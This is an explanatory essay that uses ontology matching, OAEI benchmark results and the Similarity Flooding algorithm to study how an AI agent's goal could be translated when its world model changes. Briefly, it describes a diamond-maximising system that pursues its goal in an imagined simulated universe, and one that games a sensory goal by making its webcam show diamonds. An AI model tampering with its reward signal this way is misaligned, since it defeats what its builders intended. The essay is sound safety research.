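# Ontology matching as a precedent for translating goals between world models

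## The problem and the basic terms of ontology matching

Ontology matching is the branch of computer science that studies how to find which terms in one formal description of a domain correspond to terms in another. Companies need it to merge their product catalogues, and museums and hospitals need it to search each other's records, because separate teams describe the same things in different vocabularies.

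A similar problem arises in AI safety research. An artificial agent uses a model of the world to predict and evaluate the results of its actions, and its designers may state its goal in terms of the things in that model. If a better model later replaces the first, the goal may refer to things that the new model does not contain. A person or procedure must then restate the goal in the new model's terms. Engineers have worked on matching since the 1980s, so their methods and failures may help with this problem.

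### A goal that counts carbon atoms

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc named this problem an ontological crisis. An agent's utility function assigns each state of the world a number for how desirable it is. If the function refers to states or objects in the old model, the agent must translate the function before it can evaluate anything in the new model. A wiki entry on the forum LessWrong gives the human parallel of a religious believer who loses faith and has to rebuild aims that no longer make sense.

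*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives an example of a goal that looks completely precise. The system is to make as much diamond as possible, and the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know atomic physics but no nuclear physics. Their system's world model represents each atom as a token, with a type number for its element (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it bonds with. The goal is then a short routine that counts the type-6 tokens whose list holds exactly four other type-6 tokens, and within that model it always gives a clear answer.

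Now the system learns nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but no type-6 tokens for the routine to count. To a person, it looks obvious that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons, that a bond is a sharing of electrons, and that the routine should count those instead. The Arbital article calls this step utility rebinding and treats it as an open problem, for which its author knew of no candidate formula.

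A system that does not rebind its goal can keep acting on it even when the goal no longer refers to anything. In a deliberately unrealistic thought experiment, Arbital describes a version with unlimited computing power whose designers let it consider only universes made of classical atoms. When evidence for quantum physics reaches its camera, the simplest explanation left to it is a classical universe containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the camera. The system would then try to maximise diamond in that imagined outer universe, and it is hard to say what it would do in the real one.

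Rebinding also raises a question that physics cannot settle, which is whether a crystal of carbon-14 counts as diamond. The atomic model had one kind of carbon, but the nuclear model distinguishes ordinary carbon from carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons, forms the same bonds and weighs more. The old goal doesn't answer this, because nobody could have expressed the question in the old model. Arbital compares it with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, once we describe persons by their brain regions and cognitive abilities. We may know every relevant fact about chimpanzees and still have to decide how much to care about them. The system could ask its programmers, but it would first have to find them, and its definition of "programmer" may also depend on the old model.

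One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which keep the same form whatever model the agent adopts. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders want changes in the world, and the inputs are only a proxy for those changes. In the diamond case, a system whose goal is to receive pictures of diamonds can simply arrange for its webcam to show them.

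According to Arbital, the problem is likely to arise long before a revolution in physics, when a system finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds in its model while its physics stays the same. Researchers have already built programs that revise their own ontologies as they run.

### From database schemas to the Semantic Web

Engineers met the practical version of the problem in databases. A schema describes a database's tables, its columns and the constraints on them. *A survey of approaches to automatic schema matching* (Rahm and Bernstein, 2001) dates research on combining independently developed schemas to the early 1980s. *A Comparative Analysis of Methodologies for Database Schema Integration* (Batini, Lenzerini and Navathe, 1986) compares twelve complete methods for doing so.

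Their introductory example has two small schemas about books. "Topics" in one means the same as "Keyword" in the other. "Publication" in the second schema is broader than "Book" in the first, since it also covers journals and proceedings. The publisher is an entity in one schema and an attribute of a publication in the other. To merge the two, the designer has to rename "Topics" or "Keyword", turn the attribute into an entity, and add a statement that every book is a publication. A person can do this easily with two small diagrams, but matching large schemas by hand is slow, expensive and prone to error, as Rahm and Bernstein point out.

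The World Wide Web made the task larger. In *The Semantic Web* (2001), Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila proposed extending the Web so that pages would carry data that programs could process by meaning. They showed how mismatched meanings cause errors with the example of a business that hires clowns to deliver balloons to its customers. The clown service copies the "addresses" from the customer database into its own, but these are billing addresses and many are post office boxes, so the clowns are sent to post offices. To prevent such errors, they proposed giving each concept its own identifier and publishing ontologies that define the concepts and relate them to each other. One ontology could then state, for instance, that its "zip code" is equivalent to another's "postal code".

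In *Semantic Integration*, Noy (2004) reported wide agreement that finding these equivalences was a major bottleneck, because the ontologies were too numerous and too large for people to do most of the work by hand. Noy also thought it unrealistic to hope that everyone would agree on one ontology, or even on a few.

The word "ontology" comes from philosophy, where it means the study of what exists. Gruber (2009), in *Ontology (Definition)*, traces how AI researchers borrowed the word for something engineers design for a purpose. In computer science, an ontology is a formal description of a domain: its classes, properties and individuals, and the axioms that relate them. "Book" may be a class, "title" a property, and one particular novel an individual, or instance, of the class. An axiom might state that every book is a product. Writers on AI goals use the word more loosely, for the set of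 things an agent's world model contains.

The main difference between ontologies and database schemas is that ontologies have explicit, logical definitions from which a reasoning program can draw conclusions. But Shvaiko and Euzenat observe in *Ontology Matching* (2013) that the same matching methods often work for both, because both supply a vocabulary and put some limits on what its terms can mean.

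### What goes in and what comes out

A matcher is a program that takes two ontologies and returns an alignment, which is a set of correspondences between them. It may also take settings, a partial alignment to extend, and outside resources such as a dictionary or a medical thesaurus.

A correspondence consists of a term from the first ontology, a term from the second, the relation between them, and usually a confidence between 0 and 1. The usual notation is (e₁, e₂, r, c). *OM4OV* (2024) gives an example from two ontologies about academic conferences, in which "ProgramCommitteeChair" in one is equivalent to "Chair_PC" in the other, with a confidence of 0.90. Equivalence is the most common relation. A term can also be broader or narrower than its counterpart, and some matchers can report that two classes are disjoint, meaning that nothing belongs to both.

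Shvaiko and Euzenat use the case of one online shop that buys another and has to combine the two catalogues. The first shop's ontology has the classes Product, Book and Person, and the second has Monograph and Human. Both have a property called "title". Three correspondences between them look like this (the relations for the two pairs of classes are Shvaiko and Euzenat's, and the rest is for illustration):

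| First shop | Relation | Second shop | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | is broader than | Monograph | 0.85 |
| Person | is narrower than | Human | 0.70 |
| title | is the same as | title | 0.95 |

The first row allows the merged shop to list every monograph as a book, but not the reverse, because some of the first shop's books may not be monographs. A matcher that returned "same as" for this pair would have found the right two terms but the wrong relation between them.

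All three rows link one term to one term. Many matchers return only correspondences of this kind, but some pairs of ontologies also need complex correspondences, which link a term to an expression built from several terms.

Each matcher computes the values in the confidence column in its own way, so they can't be assumed to be probabilities. *OM4OV* notes that a matching system applies its own interpretation of "match" as well as its own assessment of confidence. A score of 0.9 from one program therefore need not mean the same as 0.9 from another. The score also doesn't measure the consequences of relying on a correspondence. According to *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub* (2026), merging two ontologies based on a high-confidence correspondence can produce a contradiction or statements that neither ontology's author intended. The paper therefore treats matching and logically testing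 the result as separate stages.

### Names, structure and instances

Matchers draw on three main kinds of evidence: names, structure and instances. Names may be spelled similarly, as "Cust" and "Customer" are, or a dictionary may link words that share no letters. Structure helps because two terms are more likely to correspond if their neighbours do, as when "Address" and "CustomerAddress" each contain a street, a city, a state and a postal code. Classes that share instances also probably overlap, as when the two shops file many of the same titles under Book and Monograph.

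Most matchers combine several of these. Even so, Rahm and Bernstein concluded that no program can in general find all the matches between two schemas by itself, because part of a schema's meaning is usually missing from its formal description and often from its documentation. In the clown service, for example, nothing in the word "address", and perhaps nothing in the database, recorded that the addresses were for bills. Rahm and Bernstein therefore wanted matchers to propose candidates, which a user would accept, reject or change. In *Generic Schema Matching, Ten Years Later* (2011), Bernstein, Madhavan and Rahm still found that the best algorithms made many mistakes, especially without a person to check them.

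### How to score an alignment

Researchers evaluate a matcher by comparing its output with a reference alignment, which is a set of correspondences they treat as correct. People usually make or check these correspondences. The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has run such comparisons every year since 2004.

Suppose the reference alignment for two ontologies contains ten correspondences. A matcher returns eight, and six of those eight are in the reference alignment.

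- Precision is the share of returned correspondences that are right: 6/8 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of right correspondences that the matcher returned: 6/10 = 0.60.
- F-measure is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a matcher cannot get a high score by returning a single safe correspondence or every possible pair.

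Whether 0.67 is good enough depends on the use. Shvaiko and Euzenat contrast two merging banks, which need a correct and complete alignment, with a search service, for which an approximate one is enough. They also asked for measures that fit the application better than precision and recall do. One weakness of precision and recall is that they give every correspondence the same weight. If a matcher gets 999 correspondences right and one wrong, its precision is 99.9%, even if the mistake is in the only term that matters to the user, which for the diamond system would be "carbon".

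### Finding an alignment, translating data and translating a goal

An alignment is a list of statements about terms. People make alignments to use them in other tasks, which Noy's survey discusses under the heading "We have the mappings. Now what?" These uses are easy to confuse, and much of the comparison between ontology matching and AI goals depends on distinguishing them.

Matchers **find the alignment**, and precision and recall measure how well they do it. In the diamond example, a good result would link the old model's "carbon atom" to the new model's "nucleus with six protons, together with its electrons".

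**Translating data or queries** comes after matching. The glossary of Euzenat and Shvaiko's book *Ontology Matching* defines data translation as turning instances described in one ontology into instances described in another. For a query, the question has to be translated into the other ontology's terms and the answers translated back. An alignment is seldom enough for either task. Bernstein and colleagues explain that a person or program must also turn the correspondences into constraints on the data, and then into functions that a computer can run. In a simple example from Rahm and Bernstein, one database stores a customer's first and last names separately and another has a single "Contact" field. A correspondence records that these fields belong together, but not that the first and last names should be joined in that order.

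**Translating a goal** is a different task from translating data. Suppose an old record states that a stone contains a certain number of carbon atoms. The alignment above turns this into a statement about the same number of six-proton nuclei, which is true whatever isotopes the stone contains, so the data translation succeeds. A utility function, however, must give a value to every state the new model can describe, including a crystal made entirely of carbon-14, which appears in no old record. That crystal has full value if the goal counts every six-proton nucleus, but none if the goal excludes carbon-14. The old records cannot be used to choose between these readings, because natural carbon contains only traces of carbon-14 and the old model did not distinguish isotopes. A reference alignment would not settle the question either, because the link from "carbon atom" to "nucleus with six protons"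 would count as correct whichever reading the designers would have chosen.

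## Matching two anatomies by the names of their parts

A shared name is the simplest evidence that two terms correspond, and one of the OAEI's longest-running tasks shows how much a matcher can do with it. The task is to match the Adult Mouse Anatomy, an ontology with 2,744 classes for the parts of a mouse, with 3,304 classes for human anatomy from the US National Cancer Institute's thesaurus. The reference alignment contains 1,516 of the about nine million possible pairs.

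### How the OAEI runs a campaign

The OAEI began with two contests in 2004, and since 2006 it has presented its results each year at the Ontology Matching workshop. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025*, by Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, reports that the year's campaign had 12 tracks and 20 participating systems. A track is a set of matching tasks on one theme, such as anatomy, archaeology or product catalogues.

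Each campaign has three phases. First, the organisers release the test ontologies, participants report errors in them, and the organisers freeze the data. Developers then run and adjust their matchers. Finally, the organisers run the submitted programs and score the output. Since 2024, a developer whose program needs a lot of hardware may submit the finished alignment instead of the program. The rules in OAEI (2026) let a matcher adapt to general features of its input, such as German labels, but forbid it to recognise a particular test by its web address or the name of a class.

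The anatomy task is an open test, so its reference alignment is public and developers can score their systems before they submit. Parts of the multilingual track are blind, which means the organisers withhold the reference alignment.

OAEI's *Results for the Anatomy Task* explains that the organisers of the 2006 anatomy track could not supply a reference alignment because the ontologies were too large and aligning them needed too much expertise. They also could not check by hand the more than 8,000 correspondences that four systems had proposed. The present task exists because Martin Ringwald and Terry Hayamizu of Mouse Genome Informatics, a research database on laboratory mice, provided a first mapping, which Elena Beisswanger later helped to improve. An AI system's old and new world models would probably come without a reference alignment, so nobody could compute precision or recall for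 a translation between them.

### Equal names and similar names

The simplest matcher pairs two classes if their labels are equal after normalisation, which removes differences in capitalisation and punctuation such as underscores. For example, "Alveolar_Epithelium" becomes "alveolar epithelium". The OAEI uses a program of this kind, StringEquiv, as a baseline. In 2025 it returned 946 correspondences, of which about three were wrong. Its precision was 0.997, its recall 0.622 and its F-measure 0.766.

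The baseline does so well partly because many counterparts have nearly the same name. OAEI's *Anatomy* (2026) explains that the names are so similar because people had already harmonised the two ontologies by hand. No one does this for a world model that an AI system learns by itself.

A program can find equal labels without nine million comparisons by building an inverted index for each ontology, a table that lists the classes for every label, as a book's index lists the pages for every word. Labels that appear in both tables give the candidate pairs. LogMap, a matcher that has entered every campaign since 2011, starts this way. It stores each label as a set of words, adds synonyms and other variants, and passes the pairs it finds to later stages that examine structure and logical consequences. LogMap completes the whole anatomy task in eight seconds.

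Exact lookup fails on small differences in wording. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "alveolus epithelium" in the mouse ontology and "Alveolar_Epithelium" in the human one, which both name the lining of the lung's air sacs. Edit distance can detect this likeness by counting the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. After normalisation the distance here is two (u becomes a, and s becomes r) in a string of 19 characters, so a common similarity measure gives 1 − 2/19 ≈ 0.89.

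But unrelated parts of the body can have names that are just as close. The ilium is a bone of the pelvis and the ileum is a section of the small intestine, yet their names differ by one letter. In *OntoAligner-Ensemble*, Babaei Giglou, Auer and colleagues (2026) ran the anatomy task with a matcher that accepted labels with a similarity of at least 0.7. Recall rose to 0.767, but precision fell to 0.538. That works out at roughly 220 more correct correspondences than StringEquiv found, and a thousand more wrong ones. The F-measure was 0.632, well below that of exact equality.

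Normalisation can also create false matches. Many programs reduce words to their stems so that "bones" matches "bone", but a common stemming procedure also reduces "organization" to "organ". *How Does A Text Preprocessing Pipeline Affect Syntactic Ontology Matching?* (2024) treats such false matches as a separate problem and proposes using a language model to repair them.

### Synonyms and a third ontology

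A matcher can avoid some of these errors by using names that people have already recorded as equivalent. The human ontology lists "Epithelia of lung alveoli" as another name for the alveolar epithelium, and the matcher can add each such synonym to its index.

Matcha, a matcher developed in Lisbon, combines several kinds of comparison. Silva, Faria and colleagues, in *Matcha results in OAEI 2025*, list its components:

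- One looks for exact matches among all the names of each class, and gives a match more or less weight depending on where the names came from.
- Another compares the words in two names with a weighted Jaccard index. The plain version of this index divides the number of shared words by the number of different words in both names together, and weighting can make a rare word count for more than a common one such as "epithelium".
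- A string matcher applies one of four measures of similarity between strings.
- A mediating matcher looks for links through a third ontology.

The mediating matcher can connect names with dissimilar spellings. Suppose one ontology has "forelimb" and the other has "upper extremity". Comparing their letters won't pair them, but if a third ontology lists both names under one class, the matcher can use that class to connect them.

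LogMap-Bio works like LogMap but also searches a public library of biomedical ontologies for mediators. On the anatomy task, it found about 95 more correct correspondences than LogMap, which raised recall from 0.848 to 0.911. However, precision fell from 0.917 to 0.885, and the run took 1,750 seconds instead of eight.

### What recall+ reveals

These are the 2025 scores of eight of the programs, including the baseline. LogMapLt is a light version of LogMap that uses only some of its core components. LogMapLLM and Agent-OM both call a language model.

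| System | Precision | Recall | F-measure | Recall+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcha | 0.951 | 0.931 | 0.941 | 0.820 |
| Agent-OM | 0.959 | 0.883 | 0.920 | 0.698 |
| LogMapLLM | 0.964 | 0.842 | 0.899 | 0.588 |
| LogMap-Bio | 0.885 | 0.911 | 0.898 | 0.766 |
| LogMap | 0.917 | 0.848 | 0.881 | 0.602 |
| LogMapLt | 0.962 | 0.728 | 0.828 | 0.288 |
| StringEquiv | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.766 | 0.000 |
| LSMatch | 0.952 | 0.634 | 0.761 | 0.037 |

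The last column shows recall+, which OAEI (2025) uses for the harder part of the task. It is recall computed only on correspondences whose two labels still differ after normalisation. These make up about 570 of the 1,516 correspondences in the reference alignment, and StringEquiv by definition finds none of them.

Matcha and Agent-OM are two points apart on F-measure but twelve points apart on recall+, so Matcha misses about 100 of the harder correspondences and Agent-OM about 170. LSMatch has a respectable F-measure but finds fewer than one in 25 of the harder correspondences. LogMapLLM has a higher F-measure than LogMap because it is more precise, but its recall+ is slightly lower. Its language model checks pairs that LogMap has already proposed, so it can remove wrong pairs but cannot add ones that LogMap missed.

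Recall+ is also the more relevant measure for a change of world model, because a term that keeps both its name and its meaning needs little translation.

### Matchers built on language models

A language model trained on medical text may link "forelimb" to "upper extremity" even if no ontology lists them together. Running it on nine million pairs would be slow and expensive, so most matchers that use a language model first retrieve a few promising candidates for each class and then prompt the model to choose among them, as Lushnei and colleagues describe.

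The retrieval step often uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. Training makes the lists for texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The program compares classes by the angle between their lists and keeps the nearest ones. With three candidates for each mouse class, the model has to judge 8,232 pairs.

Qiang, Wang and Taylor describe a more elaborate version in *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025*. Agent-OM makes three ranked lists of candidates, based on a class's name, its written definition or comments, and its place in the hierarchy. It then merges the lists by reciprocal rank fusion, which scores each candidate by summing 1/(k + rank) over the lists, where k is a constant. Qiang and colleagues prefer this to averaging the similarity scores, because a class that lacks, say, a written definition would get a very low average. Agent-OM keeps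 up to three candidates, and a language model checks them in both directions to catch answers it made up.

BERTMap, an older design, scores candidate pairs with its own fine-tuned version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It fine-tunes BERT on pairs of labels from the ontologies themselves, with synonyms of one class as positive examples and labels of different classes as negative ones. It finds the candidates with an inverted index of word fragments instead of embeddings.

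On the anatomy task, neither approach to the judging step has overtaken Matcha in the published scores. Agent-OM reached 0.920 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. In a paper for the October 2026 workshop in Bari, Babaei Giglou and colleagues tested three matchers with small, cheap models from the Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The matchers scored between 0.881 and 0.888. When the researchers kept only pairs that at least two matchers had proposed, the F-measure rose to 0.916, mainly because precision improved.

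Matcha therefore leads only small or ageing models, and stronger ones may well do better. It also uses a specialised collection of matchers, whereas the three small models had no tuning for anatomy. The 2025 campaign is the latest with a full published report, since these reports come out after the workshop (the 2025 one appeared on 22 December).

### Larger medical ontologies

Bio-ML, a track with five larger biomedical tasks, gives a less tidy ranking. The organisers took its reference alignments from Mondo, which brings together disease concepts from around the world, and UMLS, a large medical thesaurus. One task matches body parts in SNOMED, a clinical terminology, with the Foundational Model of Anatomy (FMA). Lushnei and colleagues count 34,562 entities on the SNOMED side and 89,180 on the FMA side, which makes about three billion possible pairs.

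The table gives F-measures from the 2025 campaign for systems that received no training examples from the reference alignment.

| Task | LogMap | LogMap-Bio | LogMapLLM | BERTMap | Matcha | Agent-OM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases (NCIT–DOID) | 0.867 | 0.908 | 0.907 | 0.883 | 0.814 | 0.753 |
| Diseases (OMIM–ORDO) | 0.589 | 0.715 | 0.626 | 0.646 | 0.617 | 0.375 |
| Body parts (SNOMED–FMA) | 0.651 | 0.680 | 0.682 | 0.790 | 0.641 | – |
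| Drugs (SNOMED–NCIT) | 0.745 | 0.737 | 0.760 | 0.730 | 0.752 | 0.446 |
| Tumours (SNOMED–NCIT) | 0.736 | 0.771 | 0.782 | 0.643 | 0.665 | 0.211 |

Three different systems come first, and none of them is Matcha, which won on mouse and human anatomy. BERTMap leads by more than ten points on body parts but trails LogMapLLM by almost 14 points on tumours.

Most of BERTMap's performance on body parts and tumours seems to come from comparing strings, not from its language model. BERTMapLt, a light version without the BERT classifier, scored 0.785 on body parts, almost as much as the full program, which won that task. On tumours it scored 0.752, far above the full program's 0.643.

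Agent-OM's low scores on Bio-ML reflect a change of model as well as the harder tasks. Qiang and colleagues used GPT-4o for anatomy but switched to the much smaller Llama-3-8b for Bio-ML to save money.

Training examples help some systems a great deal. OAEI's *Bio-ML Track* (2025) describes a second version of each task, in which participants may train on 30% of the reference alignment and the organisers test them on the other 70%. The score of BioGITOM, a matcher that uses machine learning, rose from 0.640 to 0.787 on the second disease task. In this version, BioGITOM scored highest on two tasks, BERTMap on two, and LogMap, which used no training examples, on the tumour task.

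### Have the models seen the answers?

The OAEI has used the mouse and human data since 2007. The reference alignment is public, so it may be in a language model's training data, in which case a good score could partly reflect memorization.

Lushnei and colleagues looked for signs that OAEI reference alignments had leaked into the models they tested. They found no strong evidence of it but could not rule it out, and they asked for reference alignments that organisers keep hidden. Agent-OM missed three in ten of the harder correspondences, which suggests that GPT-4o had memorised the anatomy alignment only partly, if at all. However, some of those correspondences may have been lost at the retrieval stage, before they reached GPT-4o.

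A direct test of contamination would use an unpublished alignment. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) summarises one such experiment by Macilenti and colleagues (2024). A prompting method that had worked on OAEI benchmarks lost most of its accuracy on a larger, unpublished alignment. It also failed on pairs in which one concept was broader than the other. Macilenti and colleagues attributed the drop to the larger number of candidates and to these hierarchical pairs. Contamination would produce the same drop, so separating the two explanations would require an unpublished alignment of the same size and kind as the public one.

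A benchmark score for one pair of ontologies is weak evidence about a new pair. Vernie and Grabmair faced this problem when they had nine language models each turn the same provisions of EU law into trees of logical conditions. They needed to match the conditions across trees, but no reference alignment existed, and legal experts would probably have disagreed about one. They chose the model whose matchings varied least over five runs, while noting that a consistent matcher can make the same mistake every time. They also found that two trees could match in most of their structure and still give different verdicts on many cases, and the verdicts are what matter for a goal.

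Another way to get a reference is to have matchers vote. *Improving Interoperability among Defence and National Security Ontologies* (2026) does this for a new OAEI track, and groups the matchers into families for the vote. This takes much less work than asking experts, but a mistake that most families share will end up in the reference as a correct answer.

### A plateau, and names that mislead

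Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report little substantial progress in the quality or speed of the best matchers on the tracks for matching classes and properties. They think existing strategies have reached a plateau, as earlier campaigns had suggested. Matcha scored 0.941 on anatomy in both 2024 and 2025. Individual systems can still improve. ALIN, another long-standing participant, rose from 0.851 to 0.912 in a year. But newcomers rarely beat the established systems, whose developers tend to focus on new tracks.

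On anatomy, scores have levelled off fairly close to the maximum, and some of the remaining gap may be due to the tests. Qiang and colleagues point out that some OAEI reference alignments omit some correct correspondences, so a matcher that finds one of these loses precision. Other tasks leave far more room for improvement. In one set of ontologies that Babaei Giglou and colleagues used, 692 of the 762 correspondences link a broader class to a narrower one, and no method they tried found a tenth of the total.

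Matching by name also works badly when nobody has coordinated the names. The multilingual track consists of translations of seven English ontologies about academic conferences. LogMap's recall was 0.56 on the English originals and 0.10 on pairs in different languages, though the two sets of tasks are not identical. Its precision stayed high, at 0.87, so its errors were mostly missed matches.

A shared name with two meanings is more dangerous, because the matcher returns a wrong answer with high confidence. In the 2025 track on the circular economy (the reuse and recycling of materials), every correspondence that Matcha gave its highest weight was wrong. Silva and colleagues trace most of its errors there to classes that share a name. The organisers could improve Matcha's score only by using the reference alignment to work out afterwards which weights to discard.

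*Consistency Is Not Coherence* (2026) gives an example from two very general ontologies for defence data, IES and HQDM. Both have a class called "event", but an HQDM event is an instantaneous boundary, such as the moment something begins. An IES event corresponds to HQDM's "activity", which lasts for some time. LogMap and LogMapLt both matched the two "event" classes and missed the correct match with "activity". LogMap found only three of the ten correspondences that experts had identified. An agent with the goal of preventing certain events could make the same mistake if it kept the word "event" but started to count only beginnings and endings as events.

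Some data have no names to compare. When the organisers gave LogMap unlabelled records linking drugs, genes and effects on patients, it returned no matches between them, although their connections to other terms were enough to identify them.

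## Similarity Flooding: matching by structure

When terms lack helpful names, a matcher can compare their connections to other terms. *Similarity Flooding* (Melnik, Garcia-Molina and Rahm, 2002) describes a simple algorithm for this. The algorithm gives each pair of terms a starting score and then repeatedly passes part of that score to neighbouring pairs, so that similarity spreads through the two schemas.

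### From two schemas to a graph of pairs

The paper's main example uses two staff databases. The first has one table, Personnel, with the columns Pno, Pname, Dept and Born. The second has an Employee table, with columns such as EmpNo, EmpName and Birthdate, and a Department table with the columns DeptNo and DeptName.

A program first turns each schema into a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by arrows. Tables, columns, data types and names become nodes, and each arrow has a label for the relationship, such as "column", "type" or "name". The first graph has 31 nodes and the second has 55, which makes 1,705 possible pairs.

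A string matcher then computes rough starting scores by comparing the beginnings and endings of names. For example, "Dept" scores 0.66 with both "DeptNo" and "DeptName", and "Pname" scores 0.26 with both "EmpName" and "DeptName".

Next, the program builds a new graph in which every node is a pair, with one member from each schema. An arrow runs from the pair (x, y) to the pair (x′, y′) if the first schema has an arrow from x to x′ and the second has an arrow with the same label from y to y′. For example, the pair (Personnel, Employee) has an arrow to (Pname, EmpName) because the Personnel table contains the column Pname and the Employee table contains the column EmpName.

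Scores travel along these arrows in both directions, with a weight for each direction. In the simplest scheme, a pair's outgoing arrows with the same label share a weight of 1 equally, and so do its incoming arrows with the same label. A pair with two outgoing "column" arrows therefore passes half its score along each.

### The first rounds of a small example

Melnik and colleagues show the calculation on two tiny graphs. There are no names to compare, so every pair starts with a score of 1.

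- The first graph has the arrows a → a₁ and a → a₂ with the label l₁, and a₁ → a₂ with the label l₂.
- The second graph has the arrow b → b₁ with the label l₁, and b → b₂ and b₂ → b₁ with the label l₂.

Combining arrows with the same label gives four arrows between pairs: (a, b) → (a₁, b₁), (a, b) → (a₂, b₁), (a₁, b) → (a₂, b₂) and (a₁, b₂) → (a₂, b₁). The two arrows out of (a, b) have the same label, so each has weight 0.5. Every other weight is 1, including those for the reverse directions.

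In each round, a pair keeps its old score and adds the weighted scores of its neighbours:

σᵢ₊₁(x, y) = σᵢ(x, y) + Σ σᵢ(u, v) × w((u, v) → (x, y))

Here σᵢ is the score after round i, w is the weight, and the sum covers every neighbouring pair (u, v). The program then divides all the scores by the largest one, so the top score is always 1.

In the first round, (a, b) gains 1 from each of its two neighbours and reaches 3. The pair (a₁, b₁) gains 0.5 and reaches 1.5. Dividing both by 3 gives 1 and 0.5. The table shows the first three rounds and the paper's final values.

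| Pair | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (a₂, b₁) | 1 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| (a₁, b₂) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| (a₁, b₁) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| (a₁, b) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| (a₂, b₂) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The top three pairs match a with b, a₂ with b₁, and a₁ with b₂. This is sensible, since a₂ and b₁ are the only nodes with an incoming arrow of each label.

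The program stops when the scores barely change from one round to the next, or after a maximum number of rounds. For most of their tests, Melnik and colleagues used a variant that adds the starting scores again in every round. This variant needed 78 rounds in total for nine matching tasks, while a slightly more accurate one needed 568.

In the staff databases, flooding matches "Dept" with "DeptName" rather than "DeptNo". The names "Pname" and "EmpName" are similar, which raises the score for that pair of columns and then the score for their data types, which are both kinds of text. The higher data type score then raises the scores of other pairs of text columns, including "Dept" and "DeptName", but not "Dept" and "DeptNo", because "DeptNo" is a number. The algorithm also matches the "Personnel" table with "Employee", although the two names have little in common.

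### Choosing which pairs to keep

Flooding leaves 211 pairs with a positive score in the staff example, so a filter has to choose among them. Taking the one-to-one alignment with the highest total score can separate two elements that each score highest with the other. Suppose a₁ scores 1.0 with b₁ and 0.81 with b₂, while a₂ scores 0.54 with b₁ and 0.27 with b₂. The highest total, 1.35, comes from matching a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, even though a₁ and b₁ are each other's best match.

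The filter that worked best in the tests keeps a pair only if each term is the other's top candidate. Here it would keep the pair a₁ and b₁ and leave a₂ and b₂ unmatched. The result is usually one-to-one, and a stricter version of the filter guarantees this.

### How much work it saved

Melnik and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of manual work that the algorithm saves. Suppose the user wants m correspondences and the program returns n, of which c are right. The user must delete n − c wrong ones and add m − c missing ones, instead of adding all m by hand:

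accuracy = 1 − ((n − c) + (m − c)) / m

Suppose a user wants ten correspondences and a matcher returns eight, six of them correct. The user must delete two and add four, which is six edits instead of ten, so the matcher saves 40% of the work. If more than half of the returned correspondences are wrong, accuracy is negative, because correcting the result takes more edits than starting from nothing.

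In the user study, eight volunteers from Stanford's database group each did nine fairly simple matching tasks. Three tasks used relational databases. The other six used schemas for XML, a format for structured documents, and three of those included sample data. The instructions were deliberately vague, and the volunteers had to imagine a plausible use for each alignment. The researchers left out one person whose answers differed greatly from the rest.

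For the other seven, the algorithm saved 52% of the work on average, measured in edits rather than time. The researchers used the volunteers' answers to choose the best settings, which probably raised the figure. But deleting a wrong suggestion is usually easier than finding a missing match, so the real saving in effort may have been larger.

Almost no two volunteers agreed on the right alignment for a task, even when they had sample data. In the staff example, the algorithm's six correspondences exactly match what Melnik and colleagues call the expected result. A user whose application needs only four of them has to delete the other two, and saves only 50% of the work. The schemas are the same, so the difference comes entirely from what the user wants the alignment for.

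The algorithm also depended on names. It did poorly on one task with a very simple structure, where the volunteers matched synonyms that the string matcher could not recognise. Randomly changing each starting score by up to 100% reduced accuracy by only about 15%. But when the researchers gave every pair with a positive starting score the same value, accuracy fell to 30%, even though names still determined which pairs started above zero. *SMUTF* (2024), a paper on a newer schema matcher, describes Similarity Flooding as relying heavily on similar column names.

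### Why structure can leave a tie

In the small example, structure was enough to find an alignment from equal starting scores. It is not enough if a graph has a symmetry, meaning that swapping two of its nodes leaves all the labelled arrows unchanged.

Suppose two staff databases each have a table with two date columns, one for birth dates and one for hire dates. Without the column names, both are "a column of this table with the type date", so swapping them changes nothing in the graph.

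If all pairs start with equal scores, the two columns will have equal scores after every round. In the first round, they receive the same amount because they have the same number of neighbouring pairs, with the same weights and scores. They therefore start the second round equal, and the same reasoning applies to each later round. The correct alignment and the crossed one, which matches birth dates with hiring dates, end up with the same total.

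Breaking this tie requires information beyond the graph's structure, such as a name, a person's answer, or the fact that people are born before they are hired. No method that uses only the graph and treats all its nodes alike can break it, so more rounds or a better filter would not help. Philosophers have raised a similar objection to the idea that structure alone settles what a theory's terms refer to.

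The same problem could arise with an agent's goal. If the goal favours one of two people who occupy mirror-image positions in the new world model, that model's structure cannot determine which one to favour.

### Columns with opaque names

Some databases have names that hardly help a matcher, and the learned features inside a neural network have no names at all. Tripathi, Fritz and colleagues (2022) describe such a database in *Deep Learning to Jointly Schema Match, Impute, and Transform Databases*. Their hospital changed its record system in 2018, and many items in the new system have short, meaningless names that differ from one hospital to another. Other names are ambiguous, such as "PHTN", which can stand for pulmonary hypertension, portal hypertension or pre-hypertension. A search found thousands of variables that might match the old ones, too many to check by hand.

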